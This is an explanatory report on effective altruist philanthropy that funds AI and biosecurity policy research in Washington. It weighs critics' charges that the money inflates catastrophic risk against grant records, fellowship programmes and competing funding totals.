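# Effective altruist funding of AI and biosecurity policy research, and the charge that it inflates catastrophic risk

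## Who are the funders, and what are they accused of?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. Its typical causes in the 2010s were malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Since the mid-2010s, funders with ties to the movement have also paid for much of the think-tank work on AI policy and on biosecurity, which is protection against dangerous pathogens, whether natural, leaked from a laboratory or deliberately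 designed. The largest of these funders is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its critics say the money has led policymakers in Washington to treat unproven catastrophes as established risks.

Health charity remains a large part of the movement's work. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch the movement, points out in its defence that donors have sent $1.4 billion to charities assessed by GiveWell and similar evaluators, and that these charities should save more than 340,000 lives (Singer (2026), *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*). The dispute over AI and biosecurity concerns a different part of the movement's giving, where nobody can count lives in this way.

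### Why AI and pandemics

Effective altruists have been interested in AI almost since the movement began. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces the movement's ideas to Singer's utilitarian ethics, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's studies of threats to humanity, early work on the long-term effects of AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and newly rich Silicon Valley donors who wanted evidence for their giving.

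Longtermism connects effective altruist ethics to catastrophic risk. MacAskill defines it as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time; "strong" longtermism makes it *the* key priority. If humanity stays at its present size and lasts a million years, as a typical mammal species does, future people will outnumber the living by about ten thousand to one, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism*. An event that ended the species would kill everyone alive and prevent all of those future lives. The Centre's two examples of threats to prevent are advanced AI that does not share human values and synthetic pathogens that could cause a destructive pandemic.

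Suppose, for illustration, that a grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Counting ten thousand future people for every person alive today raises that to about 80 million, which no malaria charity can match. But the estimate depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody has measured. If the true figure is one in a trillion, the grant looks poor even with future people included.

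Coefficient Giving (2025) acknowledges this difficulty by contrasting two of its causes. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%, which gives grantmakers a measurable result to aim for. The organisation writes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is "less illuminating" when the goal is to reduce the probability of catastrophic bioterrorism, and that staff rely more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison.

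People can care about these subjects without being longtermists, since a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be terrible for those alive today. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, objects that the public judges the movement by its loudest minority, and that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone.

People on both sides shift between two terms that mean different things. A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that kills or harms people on a very large scale. An *existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent collapse. The hundred-million-death pandemic would be a catastrophe, but it would leave more than 98% of humanity alive. Congress put both terms into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, global catastrophic risks involve events that could "significantly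 harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, while existential risk covers only extinction, which is narrower than the movement's usual meaning. The same law required the Department of Homeland Security and the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks, with examples including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies.

*Present harms* are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud and job displacement. A critic can take these harms seriously and accept some catastrophic risks while rejecting the existential ones.

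### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist, set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and looked for advice. They found GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the few with the best evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* describes the joint project that followed, GiveWell Labs, which would consider any cause in order to find where a donor with billions could achieve the most.

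The staff settled on three criteria for choosing a cause. *Importance* is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. *Neglectedness* is how little philanthropic money it already attracts. *Tractability* is how much difference extra money would make. A rich funder that looks for neglected fields will often become the main source of money in the fields it enters, and then almost everyone who works there depends on it. People who use the neglectedness criterion seldom dwell on this consequence, but much of the later criticism is about the position the funder reached by following its own method.

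GiveWell Labs began to look at global catastrophic risks in 2013 and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Early in 2015, Open Philanthropy published its ranking of these risks. Biosecurity came first, and the most urgent task was to hire a specialist for it. AI was in the next group, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Staff had started to ask whether mainstream computer scientists accepted the arguments in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but paused when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the same risks, was planning a conference on the subject. Two people attended for Open Philanthropy. The conference produced an open letter signed by a wide range of experts, and afterwards Elon Musk committed $10 million to research. Open Philanthropy took the letter as strong evidence that the concern was respectable, but Musk's money weakened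 the case for funding the field because it was no longer clear how neglected it was.

Soon after, in April 2015, Open Philanthropy recommended its first biosecurity grant, $300,000 for the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. Former governor Tom Ridge and former senator Joseph Lieberman chaired the panel, a policy group that advised Washington about pathogens.

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who then led Open Philanthropy, announced that the organization would make AI a major priority that year. His case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* contains both the reasoning behind the later grants and much of the later criticism.

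Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. He worried that people could misuse it for terror or tyranny, and that a capable system could cause an accident by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, or that either danger applied to the AI of 2016, but he thought the stakes were high enough to make these risks a priority. He gave lower priority to lost jobs and rising inequality because they would probably arrive gradually, would do less extreme damage and already had more people working on them.

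Karnofsky saw a risk that Open Philanthropy was thinking inside an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. He also thought that media coverage had already exaggerated the danger and that more publicity could bring premature regulation. He worried that people whom Open Philanthropy paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as they could. To test their views on outsiders, the staff asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. This is limited reassurance, because a few prominent researchers whom they suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had spent little time on the question.

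The organisation separated from GiveWell in June 2017, though the two remain close. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's, according to GiveWell (2017). The organisation shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in 2019. It became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, explaining that it now advised many donors, where it had once served mainly one. A press release from Coefficient Giving (2025) put giving from donors other than Good Ventures at more than $100 million in 2024 and more than double that in 2025, and total giving to all causes since 2014 at over $4 billion. The mission stayed the same, but the pace of giving has since changed. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, the head of its AI and biosecurity work expected to commit over $1 billion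 to AI safety that year.

### The other funders

The other individual donor named most often is Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute distributed Musk's $10 million through a grant programme that Open Philanthropy co-funded, and it also campaigns in its own name. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give, and received early support from Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund spent heavily for a few months in 2022, using money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It ended when the exchange collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried, who had been the movement's most celebrated donor, was later convicted of fraud.

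By late 2026 the funders also included the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's own wealth also depends on AI. If so, a large part of the money for restraining the industry rises and falls with its share prices.

### Four charges

In December 2023 Politico published an article about a culture clash in Washington. On one side were newcomers with effective altruist money and a fear of catastrophe; on the other were people who had worked on technology or biosecurity for years and did not recognise the newcomers' priorities. The complaints in that article, and in most of the criticism since, come down to four claims:

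1. The claims of catastrophic risk lack evidence.
2. The money bends research.
3. The emphasis on catastrophe serves the AI companies.
4. It crowds out present harms.

Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false. For example, a researcher paid by a biased funder might still reach a correct conclusion. The people who make these claims also want very different things.

The complaint about evidence comes from many AI researchers and from biosecurity specialists who doubt that a chatbot helps anyone make a weapon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species. Someone can agree with that and still fear an engineered pandemic or a more distant AI disaster. President Trump, who wants AI development to speed up, went further in September 2026 and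 called the whole idea a hoax.

The most interesting testimony on whether the money biases research comes from specialists in the funded fields, such as the biosecurity researcher Nancy Connell, who has described the effect of the grants at Johns Hopkins University. Others comment from outside the network. Mollie Gleiberman, an anthropologist who has studied the movement, said in an article reposted by Engaged Dharma (2025) that its members had built an "ecosystem to spread, amplify and validate their ideology". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI adviser, calls the grants "propaganda money". As evidence, he cited a poll, reported by Fortune (2025), in which 83% of respondents in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, against 39% in the United States. The gap is real, but the poll cannot show that Open Philanthropy's grants caused it, because the two countries differ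 in many other ways.

Grantees may also agree with their funders because donors often choose people who already share their views, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concedes in an otherwise hostile account. In that case, no researcher has changed a conclusion for money. The debate would still tilt toward the funders' views, because only the funded group, however sincere both sides are, can afford offices and staff.

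The charge that the funders serve the AI companies comes from people with conflicting views. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies about AI specialists who had come into government from outside organisations. Cruz claimed that large AI companies were using them to advance an "anti-competitive agenda", and named Moskovitz, who had been an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. He was alleging *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Moskovitz moved the Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to a charity in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies any link to effective altruism, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Sacks wants as little regulation as possible and sees the funders as a threat to the industry.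 Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) argues nearly the reverse, that the movement is too close to the companies to restrain them enough. Cruz and Sacks can both be right if the proposed rules would hurt small firms and spare big ones. Sacks and Williams are much harder to reconcile, and anyone who quotes both against the funders should say which of them they believe.

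The complaint about present harms comes mainly from researchers who study bias and discrimination in AI. They want rules for the systems that companies sell today, and they see officials spending time on systems that do not exist. Philosophers have made a broader case. Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) attacks the doctrine for putting threats to the survival of civilisation first. In the left-wing magazine Jacobin, *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) adds that the money increasingly goes to other effective altruists, and less to the distant strangers whom the movement set out to help. Karnofsky's 2016 post openly ranks catastrophe above present harms and gives reasons, so the funders can hardly deny that they do this. But a ranking inside one foundation does not show whether the funders' choice takes attention away from anyone else's work.

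The funders reply that little data can exist on a disaster of this kind before it happens, that many experts outside the movement share their concern, and that most of the industry opposes the rules they favour. Coefficient Giving argues that competing companies benefit from faster progress while other people bear much of the risk, so someone else has to fund safety work.

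## How much money is there, and who receives it?

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving published yearly totals for its work on AI and biosecurity. It committed $168 million in 2024 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", where fieldbuilding means training people and helping new organisations start. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to commit at least $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants are much smaller but have grown about as fast, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026.

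Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the organisation's giving to all causes at over $1 billion in 2025, so the AI and biosecurity figures for that year are about two-fifths of the total. Most of the rest went to causes such as global health, farm animals and scientific research.

A few very large grants account for much of the growth in 2026. The biggest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It nearly equals the whole AI figure for 2024. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving has also reduced the number of people who must approve a grant, typically to one besides the staff member who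 investigated it. It approved a $10 million grant for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

### How much of it pays for policy work?

Read literally, the AI figures exclude policy research, the part that critics in Washington object to most. Coefficient Giving gave no total for policy in the same announcement. Earlier in 2026 it advertised jobs on a new US AI policy team in *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, and expected the new grantmakers to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, "and sometimes substantially more". Another of its job adverts put the year's grants at around $1 billion for technical research, AI policy and biosecurity combined. By September, Coefficient Giving expected technical AI work and fieldbuilding alone to pass $1 billion. Either the forecast grew during the year or staff use these categories loosely.

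The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an outside digest for people seeking or making grants, counted about $400 million in public AI grants from the funder in 2025, roughly $50 million more than the official $351 million. Policy work may explain some of the gap. But the count also included a general fund for catastrophic risks and missed any grants the funder had not made public, so $50 million could be a poor estimate of the policy budget.

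Older records allow a more direct estimate. Open Philanthropy used to list its AI grants one by one, with policy and technical work mixed together. One stretch of that list, mostly from early 2025, has 24 grants with stated amounts, totaling $27.9 million. Seven of them, worth $12.5 million or 45% of the total, clearly paid for policy work. The largest of the seven was $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, and the smallest was $240,597 for a project on export controls for AI chips. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, received two, worth $3.4 million together.

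The share of the money that goes to policy work depends heavily on how policy is defined. Epoch AI and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study trends in AI, and officials are likely to be among their readers. Counting the main grants to these two groups as policy work would raise the share to 72%. The policy share of the newest money is probably much lower under either definition, because the grant to Resolution alone is nearly six times as large as all 24 of these grants combined.

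### The main policy grantees

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which analyses new technologies for policymakers, has received by far the most. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the grant that created it, $55 million over five years. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to $101.9 million.

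When CSET announced the last of these grants, it called Open Philanthropy its main funder and put its total funding at more than $100 million. The three grants alone add up to that much, so Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly everything the centre had raised since it opened, unless CSET was counting only Open Philanthropy's money. CSET expected the money to last through 2025, which works out at almost $15 million a year over seven years. The Hewlett Foundation, a large foundation with its own interest in technology policy, gave CSET $275,000 for twelve months through its October 2024 grant, *Georgetown University*. Open Philanthropy's yearly support was more than fifty times that amount.

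RAND is a different kind of recipient, a large research organisation that has lived mainly on government contracts since the 1940s and would survive without these grants. Its connection with the funder runs partly through Jason Matheny, who was CSET's first director, then worked in the White House, and then became RAND's president. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* gives his record in these jobs as a reason for the foundation's gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, which he could spend at his own discretion. Four later gifts on the same terms brought the total to $27 million. Matheny used the money for a technology policy training programme, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a centre for the study of China, among other things. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* dates a further $10 million to September 2025. That money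 was restricted to Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. These sums are probably a small part of RAND's income, but they could still be a large part of what it spends on AI policy.

The largest biosecurity policy grant, Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019), gave the center $20.2 million over three years, or $6.7 million a year, for policy research and a fellowship called the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which Open Philanthropy first funded in 2015 when it was called the Blue Ribbon panel, received $4.6 million in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's biosecurity list. The list also includes the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a younger think tank that works on AI standards and control of computing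 power, received $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Grant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Founding support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Good Ventures |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support | Good Ventures |
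| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training, research fund, graduate school, China centre | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Policy training, research fund, graduate school, China centre | Good Ventures |
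| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Tests for dangerous AI capabilities | Longterm Wiki |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | September 2019 | $20.19 million over three years | Biosecurity policy research, fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2025 | $11.51 million over two years | General support | Longterm Wiki |
| Council on Strategic Risks | 2024 or 2025 | $6.53 million | Biosecurity fellowships, policy, operations | Open Philanthropy |
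| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | 2025 | $4.6 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |

These grants total about $182 million, more than half of which went to CSET. The true total is higher. For example, RAND received another gift in July 2024, and the funder has also supported the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places policy fellows in government.

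### Weiss-Blatt's totals

The critics quote much larger numbers, many of which come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research when he argued that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured.

Weiss-Blatt's first total, half a billion dollars since 2014, appeared in Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of that year's debate about AI. The data came from the websites of effective altruist organisations and two public databases of their donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. The total excludes grants for work on present harms but includes technical research, so it counts grants to a computer scientist who studies neural networks as well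 as grants to a think tank that briefs senators.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, objected that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, which implies a cost of $5,000 per life. The full total suits his comparison, because money spent on either a computer scientist or a lobbyist can't be spent on bed nets. But it is far too broad as a measure of influence over policy.

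Weiss-Blatt soon raised the total, partly to include the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that both the $500 million total and a later one of $883 million had omitted this money. Adding it raised the two totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By November 2025, Fortune was reporting Weiss-Blatt's total as more than $1 billion.

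The $665 million is real money that one organisation received, largely as a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, whereas the earlier totals counted grants that funders had made. The institute can hold such money for years, and if it passes some of it on, a tally that also includes its grants will count the same dollars twice. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's earlier statement in the Techdirt article that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds.

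In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put the total at $2.879 billion. Adding Coefficient Giving's own AI figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026 to the earlier $1.5 billion gives about $3 billion, so the growth doesn't require any hidden donors. The new total may well be roughly right as a count of everything donors have given or promised to reduce risks from advanced AI. By the same arithmetic, about half of it would be for what Coefficient Giving describes as technical work and fieldbuilding.

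### The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion

In 2026, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report on effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic. The group claims that these donors have already deployed $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. Its president, Aiden Buzzetti, went further in the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, saying the donors had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes".

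The group's own numbers contradict Buzzetti's description. Bull Moose puts the network's political donations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. It attributes $3.9 billion to grants from Coefficient Giving, which is believable only as a total for every cause since 2014. Coefficient Giving's own count had passed $5 billion by the summer of 2026, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) put the total at $7 billion. Those grants paid for late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, campaigns for farm animals and a movement to build more housing. Few people would call a malaria vaccine a left-wing cause, and it is unrelated to AI policy.

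So how much of the Bull Moose total paid for policy research on AI and biosecurity? A rough answer takes four subtractions.

| What remains | Amount |
|---|---|
| Headline total | $43.7 billion |
| After removing pledges of future giving | $5.9 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's grants only | $3.9 billion |
| Its AI and biosecurity grants only | About $1.1 billion |
| Its policy grants only | About $180 million to $360 million |

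Nobody has spent the pledged money. Most of the pledges are promises by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth, and the value of those promises will depend on the company's share price.

Keeping only Coefficient Giving's grants removes the campaign donations and the spending of other rich people on the list, such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, the co-founders of LinkedIn and Netflix. It also reduces double counting, because money is counted only when it leaves the first funder. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, so adding both sets of grants together would count some dollars twice. One $2.32 million grant to Global Shield, an advocacy group, could still be counted twice because it appears on both Open Philanthropy's AI list and its biosecurity list.

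Weiss-Blatt's first total gives at most $500 million for AI up to the end of 2023. Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add $519 million for AI and $95 million for biosecurity. The sum, a little over $1.1 billion, is rough because it includes some money from other funders and leaves out biosecurity grants from before 2024.

For policy work, the lower figure is the $182 million in the table of grants above. The upper figure starts with $225 million, on the assumption that 45% of the half-billion went to policy, as in the 2025 list. It also includes $50 million a year for 2024 and 2025 (the gap between the outside count and the official AI figure) and $31 million for the three biosecurity organisations in the table. The 45% could easily be wrong for earlier years, but it isn't absurd, because CSET alone received a fifth of the half-billion.

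On these assumptions, between 3% and 6% of the $5.9 billion, and less than 1% of the $43 billion, paid for the kind of work that the group says has captured AI policy. It would be fair to also count policy grants from the other donors, or fieldbuilding that trains future officials, but neither would bring the total close to $5.9 billion.

### Compared with what?

A few hundred million dollars over a decade is very little compared with government spending. The US government spends billions of dollars a year on biodefence, mostly on vaccines, drugs, stockpiles and laboratories. Coefficient Giving's entire biosecurity programme is small next to that, and policy grants are only part of it. But think tanks compete for attention from Congress mainly with other policy research, so the relevant comparison is with others who fund such research. The funder looks very large beside them, as CSET's accounts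 with Hewlett and Open Philanthropy suggest.

Coefficient Giving also dominates AI safety funding as a whole, although less than it did. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives estimates for eleven funders, many of them guesses based on public information. It estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money in 2025 and should supply about 55% in 2026, even as its own giving more than doubles. Longview Philanthropy is expected to increase its giving from $60 million to $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which made no such grants in 2025, may give $250 million. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, plans to increase its giving from $30 million to $100 million. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is now small by comparison, at about $30 million. These figures cover technical research as well as policy.

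Much less is known about what the AI companies spend on policy research, because they can pay a think tank without publishing the amount, while American private foundations have to list their grants in public tax filings. A critic can therefore easily add up Moskovitz's grants, but not what Google or Meta pays. More is known about the industry's political money. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose donors include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* (2026). That is more than two-thirds of the seven-year total in the table of policy grants, but it pays for elections and advertising, so it can't be used to estimate research spending.

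## How does a grant turn into influence on policy?

Most policy grants pay people's salaries, so a grant's influence depends on where those people work. Some are *policy fellows*, who work in a government office or think tank while an outside organisation pays them. Others work for funded think tanks, testifying to Congress and sending draft text to officials. A few leave those think tanks for senior government jobs. A smaller share of the money pays journalists who cover AI.

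Congress is unusually open to this kind of help. It had its own technology office until Newt Gingrich's Republicans closed it in 1995 (Moran 2026, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*). Executive agencies can't match private salaries and take months to hire, but a 1970 law gives them a way around these problems.

### Borrowed officials

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow staff from state governments, universities, research centres and some non-profits. The agency and the lender sign a written agreement that sets out the job, its length and who pays. The agency can cover all, some or none of the cost, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from OPM, the government's personnel office. If the agency pays nothing, the lender keeps paying the salary while its employee does a federal job. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can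 extend it by another two.

Officials on loan from outside organisations must obey federal ethics law, which bars them from working on a matter in which they, their family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. This is a sensible rule for someone on loan from a chipmaker. It does much less about a donor who pays the lending organisation and wants a policy for its own sake, because wanting stricter AI rules, for example, isn't a financial interest.

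Nobody knows how many people work in government on loan. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at the four agencies it examined. The government's personnel office had no complete count for the whole government and disagreed with the auditors' recommendation to collect one.

The personnel office describes the Act as a programme for agencies, though press reports often say it also covers fellows in Congress. The House and Senate have their own ethics rules for fellows. The result for the donor is much the same in Congress as in an agency, since an outside body pays and the office gets a free member of staff.

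Effective altruists did not invent this arrangement. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was using it at the start of the Biden administration. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt's philanthropy indirectly paid an official in the White House science office who later became its chief of staff. The philanthropy had similar arrangements for other staff there, and the office's lawyers urged one person to withdraw from a Schmidt-funded fellowship. While investing in a company that sold AI to the military, Schmidt also chaired a federal commission on AI whose members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

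In July 2024, Senator Cruz complained about Schmidt as well as Moskovitz in letters to federal agencies. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, Moskovitz was paying for AI fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Cruz asked four agencies to list the people they had borrowed to carry out President Biden's AI order, which was a reasonable request given the state of the records.

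### The Horizon fellowship

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, helped start CSET and recruited its staff. Many applicants understood the technology but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. Zwetsloot wanted a programme to train such people, and Open Philanthropy agreed to try one.

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.87 million for the first class of 15 fellows. Three went to federal agencies, two to the Senate, and ten to think tanks and other non-profits. Four of those ten joined organisations that Open Philanthropy also helped fund. One went to CSET, one to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and two to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

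Zwetsloot then turned the project into a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By early 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows, and it was training another 35. The call for its 2027 class, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), explains the process:

1. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test.
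2. Those who get in train part-time for about three months. They learn how the federal government works and how to write for officials.
3. Fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps them to prepare, and the office decides whether to take them.
4. Horizon pays the salary, which is $130,000 a year for a typical fellow. The host directs and supervises all of the work.

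A donor who wanted to steer this process would find the last step hardest, because a senator's staff decide what a fellow works on each day. The start would be easier to influence. Horizon picks the subjects, mainly AI and biotechnology, which are also Open Philanthropy's subjects. Horizon denies screening applicants for ideology, and it may not need to, because the effective altruism movement's opportunities board advertises the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". Applicants who find it there probably worry about catastrophe more than the average engineer does.

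Politico brought the programme to wide attention in October 2023. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then directing work on AI legislation with three other senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had a fellow paid for by Open Philanthropy, according to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the Politico report, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI companies. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

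Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was separate. The New American, a conservative magazine, reported that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up their own organisation. Levine also denied that the funder had any say over the screening, training or placement of fellows. Zwetsloot gave a similar account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), which describes a "really hands-off relationship" and a policy of refusing money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

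Both replies are plausible, but neither settles how much Horizon depends on its main donor. The first class carried Open Philanthropy's name, and Open Philanthropy made grants directly to some of the fellows and hosts. Horizon found other donors after it became independent, but Good Ventures alone gave it $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first independent year. The staff of an organisation in that position can run it without interference and still know which subjects its main donor cares about.

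By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This split weakens the claim that the fellowship is a partisan project. The newspaper's more serious evidence concerns limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. One fellow worked on these limits at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips.

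Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. The fellow may have written all of it, but many Republicans with no ties to effective altruism also want to keep chips from China, and Banks's existing interest in the subject could easily be why he hired a fellow. Either way, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to insert "its staffers into Congress". The objection to outside pay is fair, but "industry" poorly describes a donor whose fellows work on rules that would reduce Nvidia's sales.

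A fellow's influence also depends on who else is in the office. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that apparently no House member employed anyone to work only on AI, although one Texas Republican was about to. A fellow who works only on AI will quickly become the person colleagues ask about it. Other programmes offer similar help, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists in congressional offices in 2026. But Horizon helps fund some of these programmes too. The grants listed in Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* include $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

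The larger effect may come after the fellowship ends. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review for donors, still judged it too early to be confident about the effect on careers. The fellows interviewed for the review did credit Horizon with influencing their choice of public service. For fellows who enter an agency under the 1970 Act, such moves conflict slightly with the personnel office's guidance, which tells agencies not to use the Act for career changes or to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs.

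### Reporters on outside salaries

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism uses a similar model for newsrooms, placing reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian and NBC News and paying their salaries. Its class grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names Open Philanthropy as the center's largest donor and the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as other contributors.

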